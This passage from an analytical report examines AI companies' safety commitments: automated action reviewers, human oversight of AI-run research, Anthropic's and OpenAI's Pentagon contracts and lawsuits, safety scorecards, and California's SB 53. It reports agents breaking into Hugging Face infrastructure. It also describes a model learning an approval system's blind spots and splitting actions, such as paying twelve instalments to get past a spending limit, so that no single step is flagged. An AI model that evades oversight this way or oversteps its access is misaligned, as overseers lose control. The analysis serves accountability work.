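There is a decent argument that this can make people safer. Someone who gets 80 requests in an afternoon will soon click "yes" without reading, while a reviewing model checks the eightieth as carefully as the first. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software,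 so customers' agents had protections that OpenAI's own test agents lacked.

OpenAI didn't say how many dangerous actions the reviewer would have missed or how often it would have interrupted harmless work. The reviewer was also flagging actions in old records, which is easier than reviewing an agent that can react to a refusal.

OpenAI had seen that problem internally. In July 2026, it described a long-running model used within the company and warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. Each step may look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result. Suppose a user lets a shopping agent spend up to £50 without asking. The agent could buy something that costs £540 by paying twelve instalments of £45, without ever asking the user.

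OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions. A user who approves one step at a time can miss the same problems the old safeguards missed, so restoring human approval wouldn't be enough by itself. The user would also need to see the combined effect of the steps.

### Who directs the research

The companies also use agents to develop their next models, and they make claims about who is in charge of that work. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities".

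That sentence describes September 2026 and is not a commitment about later years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a company could make that change without contradicting anything it wrote in September.

Some evidence suggests that people were still closely involved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If that share falls, the number alone wouldn't show whether the agents have improved or people have stopped checking.

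Anthropic reported in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate. It also doesn't measure how good the supervision is. A researcher who could read the results of one project closely may only have time for summaries if she supervises fifteen, and Claude may have written those summaries too.

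Checking for a human signature is too weak a test of whether a human is still in charge. A manager might receive 40 proposed experiments from an AI system each morning and approve them all in five minutes, spending seven and a half seconds on each. She would formally be overseeing the research, but it would go the same way without her.

A better test is whether people can reject the system's proposals for their own reasons and stop its work before it does harm. Even people who set the priorities may be unable to reject proposals for their own reasons if a model wrote the options and selected the results they use to choose among them. For days in July and for hours in September, people at OpenAI could not stop a system's work before it did harm, though nobody there had handed over any authority.

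A company could measure and publish how often researchers reject or substantially change an agent's plan, how long they spend on each review, and how long an agent takes to stop after being ordered to. A rejection rate near zero wouldn't prove that people had lost control, since the proposals might all be good. The company could check by inserting deliberately bad proposals and counting how many the reviewers caught.

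## Limits on weapons and surveillance in military contracts

When a company sells a model to a military, the military directs the model and usually keeps the logs. The company's limits on use then depend on the wording of the contract and on any technical controls the company still has. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI stated nearly the same limits to the Pentagon. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and signed an agreement with OpenAI.

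### Two earlier revisions

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses and listed weapons development separately. On 10 January, OpenAI replaced the policies with a shorter text that told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as one example of such harm. An army that used ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries would have broken the old rule but not the new one.

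Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". International law allows many weapons, so Google could now help build a missile that the 2018 list ruled out.

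OpenAI revised its policy by narrowing a prohibition, and Google revised its own by replacing a prohibition with a standard that requires interpretation. The texts alone can't show whether either company had already accepted work that the old wording prohibited.

### What Anthropic's contract allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has had its own version, Claude Gov, through other contractors.

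Anthropic gave the military looser rules than its commercial customers. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer systems, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use. Anthropic always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

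Only the contract enforced these two limits. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

Despite the limits, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

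### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. New contracts with Google and xAI should therefore contain the phrase too. During negotiations, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but a remark made while negotiating doesn't show what Google or xAI signed. Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic and filed a brief, in a personal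 capacity, in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which gives a different kind of reason for each limit.

He objects to fully autonomous weapons because, he says, today's models make too many mistakes. He defines these weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He accepts partially autonomous weapons and thinks fully autonomous ones may one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and says the department did not accept. Because the objection is about reliability, this limit could expire as models improve. It is also unclear whether the definition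 covers a weapon that chooses its own targets while an officer watches a screen, since that officer is still "on the loop".

The objection to mass domestic surveillance rests on principle, and better models make the problem worse. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

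The Pentagon denied wanting either use. According to DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. But Amodei was worried about a form of mass surveillance that is legal. A contract for "all lawful uses" would permit that form, so a ban on mass surveillance that covered it would still have restricted the Pentagon.

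### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped its pause pledge, took effect. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

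In a post at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defence.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the chief executive told customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei, 2026).

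The department's reasons are in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company could do this. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Amodei insists that Anthropic never sought a part in operational decisions. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic may have thought it was offering flexibility even though an officer under attack would experience the same procedure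 as a veto.

The memo's last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Lin found that the record doesn't show what concerned the executive. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new draft contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic was a hostile company.

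### Two courts and two statutes

The department had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to affect how it works |
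| Early ruling | Lin sides with Anthropic on 26 March | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation stands, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. But she did not say that the Pentagon must accept Anthropic's terms, and called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

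The judges in Washington applied a law that doesn't mention adversaries. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" refers to sabotage and similar acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that this is manipulation even if the company's intentions are "noble". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. On free speech, it found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

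Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings also seem to describe different products. The California ruling described the limits on military use as purely contractual, while the majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be true, because training may lead a model to refuse some requests even though its maker can't watch or block anything after delivery. Refusals by the commercial version of Claude had already caused trouble at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The record contains no similar complaint about the military version.

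The majority's reading could reach well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under this reading an openly declared refusal can make the developer a supply chain risk. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic made this argument when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, saying the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

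Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

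Anthropic kept its two red lines in the sense that it refused to sign them away, despite an explicit threat and at a high financial cost. It presented unrebutted evidence in California that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic itself had no way to check whether the military respected the limits while they were in force.

### What OpenAI signed

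Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced his company's deal on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The Intercept (2026) objected that the company offered no proof. The next day OpenAI published some of the clauses.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* found the deal perplexing, because two of OpenAI's red lines looked exactly like the demands that had caused Anthropic's talks to fail. The contract's wording largely explains the different outcomes. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) first allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. Anthropic had refused to accept that phrase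 without its two exceptions.

| OpenAI's stated red line | What the clause forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Cases where no such rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
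| No mass domestic surveillance (28 February) | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Monitoring under some constraint |
| No mass domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Surveillance that is not intentional |

The first two clauses forbid only what law or department policy already forbids. They do give OpenAI a contractual remedy, since it says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. But they are much weaker red lines than OpenAI's summaries of them suggest. OpenAI summarises one as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no exceptions, but the clause itself allows any such use that law and department policy don't forbid.

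### Directive 3000.09

How much the weapons clause forbids depends on department policy. The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop". It defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use in the field.

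Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones to destroy tanks in a valley. She has studied the terrain, knows of no civilians there, and limits the attack to two hours. The software's identifications are correct 95% of the time, so on average two in 40 will be wrong. In this attack, one drone mistakes a tractor for a tank.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends its picture to an operator and waits for approval. The operator may see that the target is a tractor and refuse. Under the directive, the department could decide that the commander had already exercised appropriate judgment when she chose the area, the time and the type of target. The drone may then fire at the tractor without anyone having looked at the picture.

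A serious defence of the directive's approach is that a careful decision beforehand may protect civilians better than a hurried approval. An operator who has to approve 40 pictures in a few minutes may approve all of them, and a drone that loses its radio link can't receive an operator's approval. But the two rules lead to different answers about the tractor, and OpenAI's clause adopts whichever answer the department gives. Altman's phrase, "human responsibility for the use of force", doesn't resolve the difference, since the commander is responsible for the attack in both cases.

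OpenAI says later changes in policy won't matter, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. It gives the directive's date, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The department could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time, which would let it loosen the limit by rewriting its own directive.

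### The amendment on surveillance

The original surveillance clause of 28 February was also weak. It doesn't mention purchased data, which was Amodei's main worry. Somebody could analyse millions of purchased location records under a few internal rules and say that the monitoring was constrained.

The amendment of 2 March says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the department understands this ban to cover deliberate tracking through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI says the department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement.

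The amendment is better read as forbidding surveillance outright, because its explicit mention of purchased data would otherwise have almost no effect. A government lawyer could still argue that it forbids surveillance only where the law already does, because its first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". If the ban is outright, the Pentagon accepted a limit on something the law permits, three days after Hegseth had written that it "must have full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. That makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon found any such limit intolerable.

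The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for unintended surveillance. An analyst investigating a foreign company might ask the model to summarise all the company's contacts, and the answer might include profiles of 300 Americans whom nobody set out to monitor. Amodei warned during the negotiations that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

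### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls than on the contract's clauses, and these controls give its arrangement advantages over Anthropic's. The department can use the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI controls the filters and can update them. Cleared OpenAI staff also work with the government. OpenAI claims that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, whereas Anthropic had no way to verify compliance with its own.

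OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its connection, but less so for the 40 drones in the valley if their radio links work. A model in a distant data centre could pick targets from the drones' pictures and send back instructions without running on any drone.

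OpenAI says its staff will be "in the loop", but it doesn't say that they will approve individual uses. It describes engineers who help the government and researchers who help improve the systems over time. Approving individual uses would give OpenAI the role that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of demanding.

Amodei told his employees on 27 February that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". After the message leaked, he apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He had written it before OpenAI published any clauses and before the amendment. OpenAI's controls may well stop some forbidden uses, but a filter can act only on the information it receives, which may not show whether a set of coordinates is meant for a weapon or a supply truck.

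### Who should set the limits

The government's central argument is that elected leaders should control military decisions because voters can remove them, which they cannot do to an executive like Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". Company limits can also make operations harder to plan. If five suppliers each impose their own, an officer has five sets of rules to follow, and any of the companies may interpret its rules differently from the way the officer does.

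Amodei accepts much of this. He agrees that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He claims only that Anthropic may decline to sell its product for two purposes. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to do so. But the argument doesn't by itself justify stopping the company from doing unrelated business with defence contractors.

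A second reply is that a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses. A helicopter maker can state a maximum load without taking over military decisions. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which is based on how often its models make mistakes. But Claude might be very good at surveillance, so Anthropic bases that limit on a political judgement about privacy. The government's claim that elected officials should make such judgements is strongest here.

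But "elected officials" can mean the president or Congress. A contract for all lawful uses is subject to the limits Congress has enacted, and the department decides for itself where Congress has not legislated, as with buying data. Amodei notes that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the practice, but he says it remains legal. Directive 3000.09 is also the department's own policy. If Congress passed a law on either subject, both companies' clauses would matter much less.

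OpenAI's reply to the government is more accommodating. OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits, but that the only good path is "deep collaboration" between AI companies and the democratic process. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. This approach got OpenAI a contract and, within days, a better clause on surveillance. It also left the question of when a weapon needs human control to the Pentagon's own policy.

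### What classified use hides

Outsiders can read the clauses OpenAI chose to publish, but not the rest of the contract. An unpublished clause could define "surveillance" narrowly or let the department suspend a filter in an emergency. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms comes from its lawsuits, and its emails with Michael would probably still be private if the company had given in.

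Secrecy also covers how the military uses the model. To judge whether the military kept to a limit on autonomous weapons, an outsider would have to know which systems used the model, what it recommended, and whether a person reviewed the recommendation before the attack. A news report may reveal that an attack took place and that Claude played some part in it, but not how the decision was made. After the strike in the campaign against Iran, even Amodei didn't know how the military had used Claude.

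OpenAI should be able to learn more, because it runs the filters and has staff with security clearances, but those staff can't publish what they see. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but it doesn't promise in its post to tell the public why. Without an explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether the contract had ended over a violation or a disagreement about price.

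Public records are not enough to judge whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits were followed during classified work. Anthropic never had the missing evidence. OpenAI may have some of it, but the public would have to rely on the company's own account.

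## What the scorecards measured and found

Checking a promise against a release or contract takes a lot of work and covers only one company. Four groups have instead graded many companies at once. One group gave Anthropic 34% based on the wording of its policy, not on what the company did, so the score doesn't show how many promises Anthropic kept.

### The February 2025 deadline

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul were due by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project then released its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which covers the sixteen original signatories. In a 19 February press release, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise".

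The group must have meant that each of these companies had missed at least one component of the commitments, not that they had done nothing they promised, since Meta had published a framework that month and xAI had published a draft. Mistral had not published a framework. The Seoul text in AGORA spreads the commitments over eight numbered paragraphs, so a company could publish on time and still fall short on another component, such as its thresholds.

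The tracker is now mostly history, because xAI and others have since replaced the documents it graded.

### Public evidence for the White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models by attacking them, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 decisions across the sixteen companies.

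The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise, including when the researchers found nothing on the subject.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, although two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers say the vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

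The average score was 53.3%, with Apple lowest at 13.3% and OpenAI highest at 83.3%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Anthropic 24, so a different score on one indicator could have tied them. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. This may be because its members are more careful, or because large AI developers publish more about themselves.

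Companies did worst on securing model weights. The three indicators cover whether a company describes its security for the weights, has a programme to detect dishonest insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%, which matches the average in Wang and colleagues' abstract but not the 22.9% in their results.

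This result is less alarming than it looks, because some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The researchers accept both points but reply that, for each indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so people can tell where they came from. This figure is inflated because companies that don't make models that generate sound or images got full credit. The eight companies that do averaged 83.9%.

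### The wording of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' frameworks, not their actions. They published their scores in December 2025 and revised them in March 2026. The figures here come from the revision.

The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 50% on one it covers moderately well. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers gave more important criteria more weight, and each of the four parts of a framework counts for a quarter of the total.

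The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would have Anthropic's executive in charge of safety policy, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a management risk committee like the one at G42. It would score 54%, three times the median.

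The 54% score is strong evidence that people already know how to write better frameworks, though more so for some parts of a framework than others. In governance, the imaginary company would score 75% against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers. In risk analysis it would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. The researchers concede that a practice may work at one company but not at another.

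G42 came third with 24%. SaferAI, the non-profit behind these ratings, had helped G42 write its framework, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers disclose this help.

### Seven experts and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert opinion. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety tests and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered.

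Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 2.0 for a C and 2.3 for a C+, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but the institute's table gives a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI's average of 2.28 also fits a C on the grading scale.

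The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause if a model approached a red line. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The policies support this finding more strongly for some companies than for others. Anthropic removed its pledge, whereas OpenAI kept its halt rule but added a competitor clause, so OpenAI's rule is fairly described as weakened but not as voided. The finding concerns promises that companies rewrote rather than broke.

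### Why Google's position changes

| | White House commitments | Framework ratings | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the graders judged | Public evidence of action | Quality of the text | Expert opinion of overall safety practice |
| Evidence up to | December 2024 | Before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite | 3 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 20% | C |
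| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework to grade | F |

Google is clearly ahead of Meta on the White House commitments and in the index. That lead disappears in the framework ratings, where researchers look only at the text and Google is one percentage point behind, a gap that means little by itself.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this to Google DeepMind's wording. Meta describes in some detail how an attacker might use a model to cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind often leaves itself a choice, for example by writing that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind scored only 12% on governance. In February 2025 it named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but in September it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Google's safety research and its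 watermarking of AI-generated content impressed the institute's reviewers, but a rating of the framework does not include that work.

The difference also comes from the graders. The institute's experts graded frameworks as a separate area, using indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and still put Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-). They read later material and could weigh it as they saw fit. Because the two scorecards share indicators and evidence, their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent teams would be.

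### How silence affects a score

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish proof. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would still score zero for security. The public can reasonably ask for evidence, because the companies made their promises in public and gained a better reputation from them. But a score based on public evidence measures how much a company discloses as well as what it does.

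A company can avoid a low score in the framework ratings by not publishing a framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only companies that had published one, so Mistral doesn't appear in their results, while Cohere is last with 8%. Someone who saw only that ranking might think Cohere was the least careful Seoul signatory, even though it had done more than Mistral by publishing a framework.

### Promises that are easy to keep

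A scorecard that counted only broken promises could rank a company higher for making vague ones. For example, a company that promised an outside audit every year and missed one year in five would rank below a company that promised "appropriate oversight" and never hired an auditor, because the second company would have broken no promise.

The White House scores have a similar problem. All sixteen companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which they would do anyway to sell them. They also got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour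 contradicted them.

Stelling and colleagues avoid rewarding vague wording, but a company can still raise its score by publishing a demanding promise it doesn't intend to keep. The researchers warn that public ratings may encourage this. They also check whether a threshold exists and is clear, but not whether it is sensible, so a company could score well with a precise threshold set so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time.

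### Judgement and age

The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on OpenAI's C or were split. Small differences of opinion can also change the published grade. If all seven reviewers had graded OpenAI in all six areas, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have lifted its C to a C+. Not every reviewer graded every area, so even fewer changes could have been enough.

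The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule. Her grades may be fair, but readers can't check how much they affected the result. The institute also has a strong position. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when it released the index that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That may be a good test of a company's views, but it doesn't test whether the company keeps its commitments.

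All these scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, a month before Stelling and colleagues issued their revised scores. The institute stopped collecting evidence about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its grades don't reflect the breach, Astra's Critical rating or the September pause. These events could have raised or lowered OpenAI's grade.

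### Which scorecards could reveal a broken promise

The Midas Project had the easiest task, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish a document by a fixed date. A company that had published nothing by then had broken its promise. The tracker was less conclusive about companies that had published something, because judging them depended on what the Seoul text required.

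For most of the White House commitments, the scores can't establish whether a company kept its promise. A zero may mean only that the company disclosed nothing, and a one relies on the company's own account because the researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Public reporting is the exception. The companies had promised to publish reports, so a missing report is evidence of a broken promise. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, failed two of the seven indicators for this commitment, which covered reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. If the researchers interpreted the commitment correctly and didn't overlook a document, OpenAI broke that part of its promise.

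Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' frameworks, so their scores could not reflect broken promises. They mention one possible case, in which xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after undertaking to share its test results, but this did not affect xAI's score of 16%. The release may not have broken a promise, because xAI's framework was still a draft for unspecified future models when Grok 4 came out in July 2025.

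The scorecards are better at detecting a weakened promise, because they can apply the same criteria to each new version. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said AI research would reach one of its thresholds if it accelerated to, for example, twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. In September it referred only to "historical rates", and its score for defining thresholds fell. xAI's score also fell when it replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify".

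The institute's index draws on the widest range of evidence, including news reports and incidents, so its staff have the best chance of finding a promise that a company broke. Its survey also produces information that companies don't otherwise publish. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", which is relevant to any promise about safeguards before internal deployment. But a C for OpenAI combines its security, research, lobbying and treatment of whistleblowers, so the grade doesn't show whether the company broke a promise. The evidence that the institute publishes with the grades is more useful for that purpose.

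## When commitments become legal duties

A low grade can embarrass a company but has no legal force. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has let the state's attorney general seek fines from large AI developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union, New York and Illinois have similar rules or will soon. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-ins, it based the case on two older laws rather than SB 53.

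### What SB 53 requires

The statute covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures unreleased model weights, and handles dangers from its internal use of models. The law doesn't specify where the thresholds should lie or which safeguards are good enough.

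SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework or how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

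The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. But a court could find several violations at once, and Fortune (2026) reported that the total could reach millions of dollars.

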